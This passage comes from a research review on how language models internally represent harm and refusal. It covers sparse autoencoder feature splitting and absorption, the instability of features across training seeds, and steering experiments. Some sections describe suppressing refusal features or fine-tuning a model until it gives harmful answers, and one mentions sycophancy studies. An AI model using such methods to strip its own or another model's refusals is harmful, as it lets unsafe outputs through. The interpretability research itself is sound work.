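| Unmodified model | 4.94 |
| Three random sets of connections disrupted | 4.55 to 4.70 |
| Top 3,000 connections disrupted | −9.73 |
| Top 3,000 disrupted, position along the refusal direction restored | 4.10 |

Restoring a single number at each prompt token recovered 94 percent of the lost refusal signal. So in this model, the effects of many earlier components on refusal pass through a very narrow channel by layer 15. The result is partly due to the method, since the researchers had selected the connections for their effect on that same number. They say it does not show that natural refusal is one-dimensional.

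Their parallel study of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user, suggests that the route need not be so narrow. Changing only the model's position along a sycophancy direction reproduced less than a third of the difference in behaviour between sycophantic and non-sycophantic instructions. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because this test used paired instructions instead of disrupted connections.

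The Qwen result supports the finding from the Haiku graphs that many earlier signals combine before the reply begins, and it doesn't rely on hand-made groups. But the nodes in the Qwen graph are too coarse to show what those signals are. One MLP component could contain a poison detector, a defamation detector and a general assessment of harm, and the graph would show all three as a single node. To separate them, researchers would have to rank the connections for each kind of harm independently and then look inside the components that the rankings share.

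## When a sparse autoencoder splits one concept into many features

A sparse autoencoder can separate signals that a coarser graph combines in one node. But its training objective favours narrow features, so it can produce separate features for poison requests, defamation and stolen card numbers even if the model represents harm along a single direction. Finding these three features therefore doesn't show that the model has three separate detectors. A dictionary that is too small can have the opposite effect and combine separate detectors into one feature.

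### Why narrow features cost less

A feature's activation is the amount of its direction that the sparse autoencoder uses to rebuild the model's state. In the standard version, training minimises

> loss = squared reconstruction error + λ × (sum of the feature activations)

The second term is an *L1 penalty*, weighted by λ. Every direction has length one, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the activations smaller.

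Suppose a model represents harm along a direction u, and distinguishes two kinds of harm along a direction v at right angles to it. Poison requests are at u cos 30° + v sin 30°, or (0.866, 0.5), and defamation requests are at u cos 30° − v sin 30°, or (0.866, −0.5). A dictionary could describe a poison request in any of these ways:

| Features used | Activations | Squared error | Sum of activations |
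|---|---|---|---|
| Shared direction u and specific direction v | 0.866 and 0.5 | 0 | 1.366 |
| One feature for poison requests only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shared direction u only | 0.866 | 0.25 | 0.866 |

The first two descriptions are both exact, but the one using the dedicated feature has a lower penalty. A large enough dictionary will therefore have one feature for poison and one for defamation, but none for u. Refusal might depend entirely on u, yet the only trace of u in the dictionary would be a cosine of 0.5 between the two narrow features.

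A larger dictionary doesn't restore u, because activating a third feature would only add to the penalty. The size of the shared part doesn't matter either, since cos θ + sin θ is more than 1 for every angle between 0 and 90 degrees. Many newer dictionaries replace the L1 penalty with a limit on how many features can be active at once. This limit also favours splitting, because the shared description uses two features and the dedicated one uses only one.

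In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) proves more generally that a dictionary optimal for the L1 objective has no feature that is active only when another feature is. Such a dictionary therefore can't contain both a "harm" feature and a "poison" feature that is active only when "harm" is. Dorrell concludes that splitting is probably not evidence that networks lack hierarchies of concepts, since this kind of dictionary would split a hierarchy anyway.

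Finding a broad feature in a large dictionary is therefore more informative than failing to find one. The 30-million-feature dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku contains general harmful-request features as well as features for particular harms, despite the pressure towards narrow ones. Under Dorrell's rule, both kinds may coexist because they are mostly active in different sorts of text, so the narrow features don't depend on the general ones being active. However, Haiku's dictionary is a transcoder, so a theorem about sparse autoencoders may not apply exactly.

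### When a small dictionary merges separate detectors

If the dictionary in the example had room for only one feature, the best choice would be u, which leaves an error of 0.25 on both kinds of request. A feature for poison alone would leave no error on poison requests but 0.75 on defamation requests, an average of 0.375. So the same model would appear to have one general harm feature in a small dictionary and two narrow ones in a larger dictionary.

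But a small dictionary can also produce a general harm feature when the model has no such variable. Suppose a model has separate detectors for poison and defamation, and their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.2, perhaps because both lead to refusals. A single feature halfway between them leaves an error of 0.4 on each kind of request, while a feature for only one of them leaves an average error of 0.48. If the sparsity penalty is small, training will merge the detectors into one feature, and researchers will probably label it "harmful request".

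Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, suspected this kind of merging in a small model. Their smaller dictionaries contained features that were active on every instance of a single token, such as a "P" at the start of a word, which was odd because the model didn't need its MLP layer to recognise one token. Their larger dictionaries instead contained many "P" features, each active in different contexts and with different effects on the model's predictions. They concluded that the model had learned these separate features and that the small dictionary had failed to separate them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports that merging increases as the dictionary gets narrower, and attributes it to the reconstruction term in the objective.

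### Does a larger dictionary get closer to the truth?

Bricken and colleagues were also the first to describe feature splitting. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on a one-layer model with 512 neurons. The smallest dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. A dictionary of 4,096 features had three base64 features, and one of 16,384 had many more.

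The three features corresponded to real differences in the text. One fired mainly on letters, another mainly on digits, and the third on base64 strings that encode readable text. The digit feature did much less to predict that another digit would follow, which makes sense because the tokenizer would have joined two adjacent digits into one token. Splitting can therefore reveal distinctions that affect the model's behaviour, and the same could be true of a split between poison and defamation.

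Dorrell shows that, as a dictionary becomes extremely wide, training under the L1 objective keeps splitting features until each separate direction in the data has its own. A dictionary could then divide poison requests by poison, by language and by politeness, without reaching a natural stopping point. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives a simple case in which 1,000 randomly constructed features achieve a lower loss than the best possible pair. Dorrell's result counts against the conjecture by Bricken and colleagues that an unlimited dictionary would return a set of "true features", which smaller dictionaries summarise. If that conjecture were right, the narrow harm features in a large dictionary would be closer to the model's own units than a broad harm feature would be.

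In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested the conjecture more directly. They compared eight dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B. Their method, *stitching*, inserts a feature from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the feature adds information that the smaller dictionary missed. If it gets worse, the smaller dictionary already represented the same information, which is now counted twice.

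In a dictionary with 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in one with 768. One of these was active on the phrase "make sure", and the smaller dictionary reconstructed text containing that phrase unusually badly. Most of the others described material that the smaller dictionary already covered, but divided it differently. So when a larger dictionary has more harm features, some may be pieces of a broad feature and others may concern harms that the smaller dictionary left out.

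Stitching can't show whether the model has a shared representation of harm, though. Leask and colleagues treated two GPT-2 features as versions of each other if their cosine was at least 0.7. Both of our examples meet that threshold, since each narrow feature has a cosine of 0.87 with u in the shared-direction example and 0.77 with the merged feature in the separate-detectors example. In both cases, adding a narrow feature without removing the broad one makes the reconstruction worse, so stitching gives the same result for a split concept as for separate detectors that the small dictionary had merged.

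A large dictionary can also depart from a model's own variables by combining them into single features. Leask and colleagues describe a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six features can describe any coloured shape, but each description uses two of them. A dictionary with nine features can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", and use only one at a time. By the same reasoning, a dictionary trained on a model with one variable for harm and another for language could contain a feature for "harmful request in French".

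To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder, or *meta-SAE*, on the directions of the first. It described each of the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 dictionary using about four of its own 2,304 features. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

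A meta-SAE trained on harm features might recover something like u. However, this one explained only 55 percent of the variation in the directions, and its features closely resembled those of an ordinary dictionary of similar size. Like other small dictionaries, it may therefore merge things that the model keeps separate. It also describes only how the directions are arranged, so it can't show whether the model uses the parts it finds.

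### General features with unexplained gaps

Splitting can also be incomplete. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found general features that seem to cover a whole concept but don't activate in cases where a narrow feature activates instead. They call this *feature absorption*.

The researchers first produced the effect in a toy dataset with four known features. A sparse autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. The researchers then changed the data so that one feature occurred only with another, as "poison" might occur only with "harm". The autoencoder's general feature stopped activating whenever the specific one was present, and the specific feature's direction now contained both.

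In Gemma 2 2B, one feature in a dictionary of about 16,000 appeared to represent words that start with S, but it did not activate on the word "short". A feature for "short" activated instead. Its direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with a probe for the initial S, about a fifth of the general feature's. But it activated about five times as strongly as the general feature does on other words, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction.

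To see whether this contribution mattered, Chanin and colleagues asked the model for the first letter of "short" and removed the "short" feature, which affected the answer far more than removing any other feature. When they first subtracted the part of the feature's direction that lay along the probe, removing the rest of the feature had no significant effect. The model was evidently still using the information that "short" starts with S, but the dictionary had stored it in the "short" feature instead.

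Absorption occurred in every dictionary tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and was more common in those that were larger or used fewer features at a time. The measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the general feature doesn't activate at all and a single narrow feature has by far the largest effect. But the tests used the first letter of a word, which is an unusually clear-cut property, so we don't know how often absorption affects a concept like harm, whose boundaries are much less certain.

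If a general harm feature were inactive on poison requests, that would not show that the model handles poison separately, because the poison feature's own direction could contain the general assessment. The same problem affects any search for features that are active on every prompt in a set. Absorption could partly explain, for example, the failure to find one feature behind all twelve "during" prompts in Haiku.

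### Dictionaries that differ between training runs

Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random numbers set by a *seed*, so researchers can repeat the training with a different seed. If the features it learns were the model's own units, changing the seed should make little difference to them.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that the random seed makes a large difference to which features a dictionary learns. They trained pairs of dictionaries on the same data in the same order and matched up their features. For a component of Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the 131,000 features in each dictionary had a close match. For the much smaller Pythia 160M, 42 percent of about 32,000 features did. Larger dictionaries overlapped less. Even with nine seeds for Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in a dictionary appeared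 in no other.

Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity well, even though the other dictionary had no similar feature. A convincing label such as "defamation requests" is therefore weak evidence that a feature is one of the model's own units.

A more recent study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), gives a less pessimistic picture. The researchers trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had about a 75 percent chance of reappearing in another run. About half the features reappeared in at least 95 percent of the runs, and about a tenth in no more than 5 percent. These results aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's because the models, dictionary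 sizes and feature-matching rules differed.

The features that rarely reappeared also mattered less to the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them as stable features, to compensate for how seldom they were active, and still damaged the predictions much less. Many of the less stable features concerned surface details such as fragments of words.

These features rarely reappeared individually, but together they occupied much the same region of activation space in every run. A synthetic test suggests how this can happen. The researchers generated data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The runs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly but divided the plane into different features, each with only about a 25 percent chance of reappearing in another run.

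Harm features could behave the same way. Suppose a model represents harm in a region of only a few dimensions. One run might divide it into fraud, violence and poison, and another into crimes, insults and dangerous chemicals. We would then learn little about the model from the number and boundaries of the features, but the region itself would be reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues say that their test shows one possible cause of instability, not that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

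Stability also doesn't show that a feature is one of the model's own variables. Dictionaries with an L1 penalty were the most stable in this study. Only 0.3 percent of their features were missing from almost all other runs, compared with about 10 percent for the main type. But the L1 penalty is the one that splits u in the worked example, where every seed would give the same two narrow features and leave out the shared direction.

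### Nested dictionaries

If large dictionaries lose general features that small ones keep, one solution is to train both at once. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) did this with nested dictionaries in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. Their version for Gemma 2 2B had 65,536 features. The first 2,048 had to reconstruct the activations by themselves, as did the first 6,144, and so on through five sizes. A general feature in the smallest set has to keep covering its whole concept, because the narrow features outside that set can't help it reconstruct the activations.

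Bussmann and colleagues first examined a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinary dictionary with 300 features had one feature for female words, which was active on "she", "girl" and names such as Lily. In a dictionary with 1,000 features, "Lily" had its own feature and the general one was no longer active on it. A nested dictionary had both a Lily feature and a feature for female names that was still active on "Lily".

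The Gemma results come from Chanin and colleagues' first-letter test. With about 40 features active at a time, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the nested dictionary and 0.49 for a standard one. The nested dictionary needed one feature per letter on average, compared with three for the standard one. But the nested dictionary explained 70 percent of the variation in the activations, down from 72 percent, and took about 50 percent longer to train.

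This is a large improvement, but it comes from a test where researchers already knew that the general property existed, and whether a general harm property exists is still in question. In the earlier example with separate detectors at a cosine of 0.2, an inner dictionary with room for only one feature would merge them, and the full dictionary would then contain a general harm feature alongside narrow ones. A nested dictionary could therefore make separate detectors look like a hierarchy with harm at the top.

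*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting also doesn't guarantee that the same features recur across training runs with different seeds or at different levels of sparsity. *C²R* (2026) proposes reducing both splitting and absorption with an extra training term that encourages consistency across samples.

### Checks that do not depend on dictionary size

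A claim about the number of harm detectors should hold across dictionaries of several sizes, each trained with several seeds. Separate features for two harms are particularly informative in a small dictionary. When two directions have any positive cosine, a single feature between them leaves less error than a feature for just one of them, so limited space favors merging them. If a small dictionary still has separate features for poison and defamation, the two probably have little in common at that layer. Researchers can also compare the subspaces that the harm features span, which may be more stable across seeds than the features themselves.

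The choice of prompts also matters. Dorrell found that real dictionaries met the conditions for an optimal dictionary on their own training data, but increasingly failed them on less similar data. A dictionary trained on web text may therefore split harmful chat requests differently from one trained on conversations.

The features' effects can help show whether a split matters to the model. In Bricken and colleagues' larger dictionary, a feature for the word "the" in machine-learning texts made words like "dataset" more likely to follow, while a feature for abstract algebra favoured "quotient". The two features changed the model's output in different ways, so the split was more than a redescription of the same state. If the features for poison and defamation have nearly identical effects on later layers, and on moral judgements and warnings as well as refusals, they may be pieces of one variable.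 If they only share an effect on refusals, separate detectors with a shared readout would explain the result just as well.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) explains that when a concept is split across several features, each has only part of the concept's influence, so scoring features individually will give a weaker signal. The paper gives this as a possible reason why fewer features passed its tests in Llama 3.1 8B (with a dictionary of 32,768 features) than in Gemma 2 9B (with 16,384).

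Some researchers now set their thresholds to allow for splitting. *Many Are My Names* (2026) assumes that a concept is split into about 2.5 features, so it accepts a feature as characteristic of a set of contexts if the feature is active in 40 percent of them. The assumption is based on published averages of 1.5 to 3 features per concept, because no one had measured splitting in the dictionary the paper used. A concept as broad as harm could easily be split into many more. It is therefore safer to remove all the features related to a harm together and compare the effect to removing an equally active group of unrelated features.

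The most direct check is to test the shared component. In the worked example, averaging the directions for poison and defamation gives u. Researchers could remove u from a poison request, which leaves (0, 0.5), and separately remove v, which leaves (0.866, 0). If refusal depends on a shared assessment along u, removing u should stop the refusal and removing v should have no effect.

Suppose instead that the model has two detectors, each of which outputs 1 for its own kind of harm and 0 for the other, and never outputs a negative number. The activations are the same as before, so the two narrow features still have a cosine of 0.5. Removing u from a poison request lowers the poison detector's output to 0.5. Removing v does the same, but also raises the defamation detector's output to 0.5. If a detector causes a refusal only when its output exceeds 0.5, removing v stops the refusal, which would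 not happen with a shared assessment. But if the detectors can output negative numbers and refusal depends only on their sum, both removals give the same results as a shared assessment.

The test is therefore more convincing if it includes a kind of harm that the researchers did not use to find u, and a behaviour other than refusal. The cosine similarity between the narrow features can't replace this test. A sparse autoencoder measures activations relative to a fixed offset, and if that offset is close to the average activation on harmless prompts, features for unrelated harms can have a cosine similarity of 0.5, as in network C.

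## Category-specific and common features behind refusal

A dictionary can split or merge concepts in ways that don't reflect the model, so we learn little about the model by counting harm features. Suppressing some features and measuring how others change is more informative. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) did this in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* for seven kinds of harmful request in two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They concluded that features for particular harms activate a small common set of features, which then causes the refusal. The Haiku graphs suggested the same order.

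### Choosing the features

The requests came from CATQA, a collection of harmful questions in eleven categories. Yeo and colleagues kept the seven categories with refusal rates above 80 percent: illegal activity, child abuse, hate and violence, physical harm, economic harm, fraud and deception, and adult content.

To choose features, they first computed a refusal direction with the difference-in-means method and kept the ten features at each layer whose directions were closest to it. They then estimated how much each of these features affected the first word of the reply, since refusals usually begin with "I". The 20 features with the largest average effect across a category's requests became that category's set.

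Seven features appeared in the sets for all seven categories in Gemma, and ten did in Llama. Yeo and colleagues call these features common and the rest of each set specific, even if a feature appears in six of the seven sets. Some of the partly shared features had labels such as "violence", "legal terminology" and "consequences".

### Suppressing one category's features and testing another

In their transfer test, Yeo and colleagues suppressed either the common features or one category's specific features, and used a classifier to identify harmful answers. They tested the effect of suppressing each category's specific features on requests from that category and from other categories. While they suppressed one group of features, they held the other group at its original values.

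In every category, suppressing the common features produced far more harmful answers than suppressing another category's specific features. It also produced more than suppressing the category's own specific features, which had little effect in Llama.

Yeo and colleagues explain this by placing the specific features earlier in the process:

> features for violence, drugs or fraud → common features → refusal

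If the category-specific features affect refusal mainly through the common features, suppressing the specific features while holding the common ones fixed should have only a weak effect. But we would see the same result if the specific features did nothing at all. To check, the researchers suppressed the specific features again and let the common ones change. They measured the common features on the formatting tokens at the end of the prompt, where these features are most active.

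| Model | Fall in common features: specific features suppressed | Fall in common features: random features suppressed | Fall in probability of "I": specific features suppressed | Fall in probability of "I": random features suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48% | 5% | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 19% | 0.37 | 0.04 |

These figures are averages over the seven categories, and the random set contained 100 times as many features as the specific one. The two experiments are fairly good evidence that Llama's specific features influence refusal mainly through the common ones. In Gemma, the specific features had more effect by themselves. Yeo and colleagues think this is because some of them are also active on the final formatting tokens, where they could influence the reply directly.

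The size of the effect is harder to interpret because "suppressing" a feature here means multiplying its activation by −3, which takes an activation of 1 down by 4. If the common features responded in proportion, setting the specific features to zero would have lowered the common features' activation by only about an eighth. Most of that activation would then come from elsewhere, perhaps from features outside the top 20 or from a general assessment of harm.

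*Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) found that some refusal features stay inactive until others are suppressed, so a weak effect from suppressing one feature alone doesn't prove that the feature is irrelevant.

The comparison between categories is less informative than it looks, because multiplying an inactive feature's activation leaves it at zero. If the fraud features are inactive on a request about physical harm, suppressing them changes nothing, whichever hypothesis is true. Any effect that transfers between categories has to come from features active in both, such as those labelled "violence".

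This makes the test quite different from the cross-category test on the toy networks. In network A, removing the poison direction weakened the refusal of defamation because that direction included the shared assessment u. Yeo and colleagues' category-specific sets exclude by definition any feature common to all seven categories, so the lack of transfer between them is not evidence against a shared evaluator.

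Llama's weak result within each category may also be partly due to the strength of the intervention. In earlier tests, the researchers found that a gentler setting worked best for Llama, and strong interventions can make its text incoherent. Their classifier doesn't count incoherent replies as harmful answers, so it may have missed some effects. But the common features did produce harmful answers at the same strength, so strength is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

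### Features close to the readout

A more serious weakness is that the researchers chose features for their connection to refusal. Suppose four poison detectors each supply a quarter of the input to a single refusal feature. Suppressing one detector lowers the refusal signal by a quarter, while suppressing the refusal feature removes it entirely. The refusal feature will therefore rank first for poison and for every other category that depends on it, which places it in the common set.

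Many separate detectors with a shared output would also produce a common set of features, made up of the features that form that output. Finding a common set is therefore consistent with either one evaluator or many detectors, and the same ambiguity applies to the core of features shared by eleven kinds of refusal.

The first step of the selection may also have left out the most interesting candidates. A general assessment of harm could be orthogonal to the refusal direction, and its features would then probably never have entered the ranking. Yeo and colleagues acknowledge that this restriction may be a poor one, but they adopted it because the highest-ranked features in Gemma otherwise often concerned unrelated subjects such as creativity and programming syntax.

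After this filtering, the common features match the refusal direction only slightly more closely than the specific ones, with average cosines of 0.23 and 0.19. Yeo and colleagues call the common features "refusal" features and the specific ones "harm" features, but these names depend mainly on how many categories each feature appeared in. One common feature in Llama has a label about violence and the consequences of conflict, which sounds more like a harm feature. It comes from layer 10, just before the layer from which the researchers took Llama's refusal direction.

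Better evidence that the refusal and harm features differ comes from pairs of requests with much the same meaning, where the model refused the plainly worded one but answered the other because of how it was worded. In Llama, the refusal features were 40 percent less active on the answered version, while the harm features were only 10 percent less active. In Gemma, the drops were 73 percent for the refusal features and 49 percent for the harm features. So the Llama features labelled "harm" can stay active when the model doesn't refuse, which we wouldn't expect if they were just part of the refusal signal.

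*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* chose each of its two groups of features by how much more active they were on one kind of prompt than on ordinary questions. Removing the content-safety group at layer 20 lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests from 100 to 55 percent. Removing the self-reference group lowered the refusal rate for questions about the model from 100 to 35 percent.

Features chosen this way can evidently have a large effect within their own category. But the experiment used at most 20 prompts per category, and its features came from just before the reply, where they may again be close to the readout.

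### Tracing back from the refusal direction

To study what happens earlier, Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, started from the refusal direction and worked backwards. They describe refusal as a process with three stages:

1. In the early and middle layers, the model works out from the prompt whether to refuse.
2. In the middle layers, it writes the result along the refusal direction, and attention spreads this signal to other token positions.
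3. In later layers, it reads the signal and, if the signal is strong, produces the text of a refusal.

The original work on refusal directions mostly concerned the second stage, and Lee and colleagues wanted to explain the first. In Gemma 2 2B, they measured how far the layer 15 activations at the prompt's last token lay along the refusal direction. They then calculated the *gradient* of this measurement with respect to the layer 5 activations, which shows how much a small change at layer 5 would raise or lower the layer 15 measurement.

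If the activation at layer 5 had only two numbers, the gradient might be (0.5, −0.2). A feature with direction (1, 0) would raise the refusal signal by 0.5 for each unit added, and one with direction (0, 1) would lower it by 0.2. Lee and colleagues calculated this effect for every feature in a sparse autoencoder, summed the results over the prompt's tokens, and looked at the features with the highest totals.

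The researchers wrote three requests that Gemma answers but that they hoped it was close to refusing. One was "Develop a strategy for hugging a person". The feature with the highest total for this request concerned sexual content, followed by features for sexual violence and domination. When the researchers added the sexual-content feature to the prompt's activations, Gemma refused, saying that sexually explicit content was against its guidelines. This shows that the feature can cause a refusal when it is added artificially. Without that change, Gemma gives cheerful advice on hugging.

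| Request | Feature added | Reason Gemma gave for refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy for hugging a person | Sexual content | It should not produce sexually explicit content |
| Strategy for hugging a person | Domination | Hugging someone without consent is assault |
| Laboratory experiment on a new bacterium | Infectious disease | The pathogen could be dangerous |
| Getting a client to pay for a service | Scam | Scamming people is illegal and harmful |

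The model's stated reasons match the added features, but they are weak evidence about how it reached the refusal. One reader commented that a model may start refusing and then make up a justification, as models do when steering makes them refuse to explain how to make a teddy bear. The gradient and the change from an answer to a refusal are better evidence.

The gradient also covers inactive features, which attribution graphs leave out. For the hugging request, the features that would most lower the refusal signal included those for social gestures, farewells and greetings. These could help the model represent a request as innocent. Lee and colleagues did not report whether adding them to a refused request would make the model answer it, which would be a useful test of how mitigating facts affect refusal.

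No feature appears in the top five for more than one of the three requests. This is consistent with separate detectors, but layer 5 may come before any shared assessment. Adding the sexual-content feature probably makes the hugging request look like a sexual one. A shared evaluator would then register it as inappropriate, while a set of separate detectors would respond through the one for sexual content.

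The evidence is also preliminary. Lee and colleagues began the work as a two-week project, wrote the three prompts by hand and chose layer 5 arbitrarily. They left testing the method on requests that the model already refuses for later work, because they suspected that the refusal signal there might be too strong for small changes to have much effect.

### Reading harm categories at different layers

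One way to look for category-specific processing is to train probes to recognise each kind of harm. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) did this for ten categories in Qwen2.5 7B in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, a paper about keeping refusals stable when a model's output is made more random. They trained the probes on about 10,600 harmful prompts and tested them on 982 others, using the activations at the last token of each prompt.

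A probe's *AUROC* is the chance that it scores a prompt from its category higher than one from outside it, so guessing gives 0.5. The macro AUROC, the average over the ten categories, was 0.937 at the best layer, the 23rd of 28. It was already 0.903 at the first layer. Probes trained on shuffled labels got 0.497.

By the first layer, attention has moved information from earlier words to the last token only once. The probe there probably relies heavily on which words the prompt contains, since a request about rifles uses different words from one about cocaine. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) similarly found that probes for subcategories of harm scored at least 0.94 at every layer except layer 2.

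These results are weak evidence about how the model refuses. Both toy networks record the topic of a harmful request, so a probe could identify it perfectly in either one, even though network A's refusal doesn't depend on the topic.

Probes can pick up more than vocabulary. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compared probes in four model families with classifiers that saw only the text. On XSTest, whose safe prompts resemble unsafe ones, the probes scored between 0.878 and 0.931, while the best text classifier scored 0.728. On a separate collection, the probes' advantage was smaller, as little as 0.03 in one family.

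The layer where a probe works best also depends on which harmless prompts are compared with the harmful ones. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) trained probes to tell harmful from harmless prompts in Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B. The probes did best in the early to middle layers when the harmless prompts were easy to distinguish, but in much later layers when they were hard to distinguish. According to the paper, this suggests that recognising meaning needs more computation than recognising a surface cue.

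### Testing upstream features on a second output

The results from Yeo and colleagues and from Lee and colleagues fit an aggregator well, because many content features seem to feed into a smaller number of common states. A patchwork of detectors that all contribute to the refusal signal would explain the results about as well. A shared evaluator is also possible, because neither study measured anything besides refusal that an assessment of harm might affect.

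The missing test would change an upstream feature and also ask the model for a judgement, such as whether the prompt could cause harm, a question used in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025). Suppose a researcher adds the scam feature to the request about getting a client to pay. Gemma now refuses, and it will probably also say that the request could cause harm. That would not show that the refusal and the judgement share an assessment, because the model could produce each one separately in response to a request that now looks like a scam.

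The researcher could then keep the scam feature in place but return the common features to their values on the original request. Both studies used Gemma 2 2B and took its refusal direction from layer 15, so combining their methods should be practical. Gemma should then help with the payment again. It should also label the request harmless if the common features carry a shared assessment, but still label it harmful if they belong to an aggregator or a readout.

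The same features would need to restore both outputs for the laboratory request when the infectious-disease feature is added. Otherwise, the model might have separate assessments for fraud and disease.

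## Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* comes closest to the missing test because it measures a second output. The paper identifies a direction that can make chat models refuse harmless requests and also say that those requests could cause harm, as we would expect if both outputs depended on a shared evaluator. But the direction varies with the kind of harm, which is harder to reconcile with a single evaluator.

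### The end of the request and the end of the template

The researchers recorded activations at the last token of the request and at the last token of the *template*, the formatting tokens around the request. Activations at both positions can contain information about the whole request.

The researchers studied Llama 2 Chat 7B, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen2 7B Instruct. Without the template tokens that follow the request, refusal of requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful instructions, fell from 96–100 percent to 59–85 percent. The researchers suspected that the models detect harm by the end of the request but form the refusal signal mainly in those template tokens.

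Harm and refusal usually occur together, so the researchers needed requests where they come apart. They collected harmful requests that the models answered and harmless ones that the models refused, such as "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", a question about finance that Llama 3 declined. At each position, they compared these exceptions with the average activations for ordinary refused and answered requests:

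> score = cosine with refused harmful average − cosine with answered harmless average

For example, a request with cosines of 0.7 and 0.5 scores 0.2, so it lies closer to the refused harmful requests. The exceptions changed sides between the two positions:

| Request | Closer average at the end of the request | Closer average at the end of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Refused harmful | Answered harmless |
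| Harmless but refused | Answered harmless | Refused harmful |

The activations therefore seem to sort requests by harm at the first position and by the model's response at the second. The researchers also checked nearby tokens, and the last token of the request was the only one where the activations sorted both kinds of exception by harm in all three models.

Some of this sorting may reflect where the prompts came from. The refused harmless requests came from XSTest, and the harmless average included other XSTest prompts, so similar wording could put the refused requests near that average at the end of the request. But wording can't easily explain why they move towards the refused harmful average by the end of the template.

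The result for harmful requests that the models answered is less conclusive. The researchers seem to have chosen these requests separately for each position, based on whether the model answered them with or without the closing template tokens, so differences between the prompts could explain part of the switch.

Another experiment separates the two signals. After further training made a model answer harmful requests it had refused, its harmfulness scores at the end of those requests barely changed. The training evidently changed the model's responses much more than it changed whatever the scores measure.

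### Two directions that can both cause refusal

The researchers computed a difference-in-means direction at each position, which gave a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the end of the template. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction at the best layer made the model refuse 94 percent of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse all of them. In the other two models, the harmfulness direction was much less effective than the refusal direction.

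In Llama 2, the two directions had an average cosine of about 0.1. A model can store the same information along different directions at different positions, so this low cosine doesn't show that the two directions represent different things. Suppose the first of two numbers represents harm at the end of the request, and attention copies it into the second number at the end of the template. A harmful request is then (1, 0) at the first position and (0, 1) at the second. The directions have a cosine of 0, even though one number is a copy of the other.

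The angle also depends on the layer. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured directions at the same two positions in Llama 3.1 8B and found them closely aligned around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular at layer 27. In the original experiments, steering with the harmfulness direction worked best between layers 9 and 13, depending on the model. A low cosine in the late layers is therefore weak evidence about the layers where steering works best.

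Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine similarity of 0.16 between comparable harmfulness and refusal directions in GPT-OSS-20B, so the separation is not unique to older models. But we need to compare how the directions affect behaviour to find out whether they represent different things.

### Asking the model whether a request could cause harm

Because both directions can make a model refuse, the researchers designed a *reply-inversion task*, in which a request that seems more harmful should make the model say yes instead of no:

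1. They take a harmless request, such as how to "kill" the lights in a room, and put it after the words "User wants to".
2. They add a question, such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?", and tell the model to answer "Certainly" or "No".
3. Without steering, the model should answer "No".
4. They add one of the directions to the activations and check whether the answer changes.
5. They repeat the test on harmful requests, where the answer should start as "Certainly", and subtract the direction instead.

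| Request and intervention | Answer without steering | Effect of the harmfulness direction | Effect of the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless request, direction added | No | Changes many answers to "Certainly" | Answers mostly stay "No" |
| Harmful request, direction subtracted | Certainly | Changes many answers to "No" | Answers mostly stay "Certainly" |

The main results are for Qwen2. The pattern was similar when the researchers asked whether a request encouraged wrongdoing or conflicted with ethical standards, and when they tested Llama 3 with another version of the question.

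The harmfulness direction therefore does more than trigger refusal language. Adding it to an ordinary harmless request can produce a refusal, but adding it in this task produces "Certainly", a word that rarely begins a refusal. Both effects are what we would expect if the request had become more harmful, which is evidence against an aggregator that affects only refusal.

This is weaker evidence for a single evaluator because, as with the scam feature, one process for refusing and another for answering the question about harm could both respond to a request that now looks harmful. That question is also close to the usual reasons for refusing, and the model's broader moral judgements might depend on other information.

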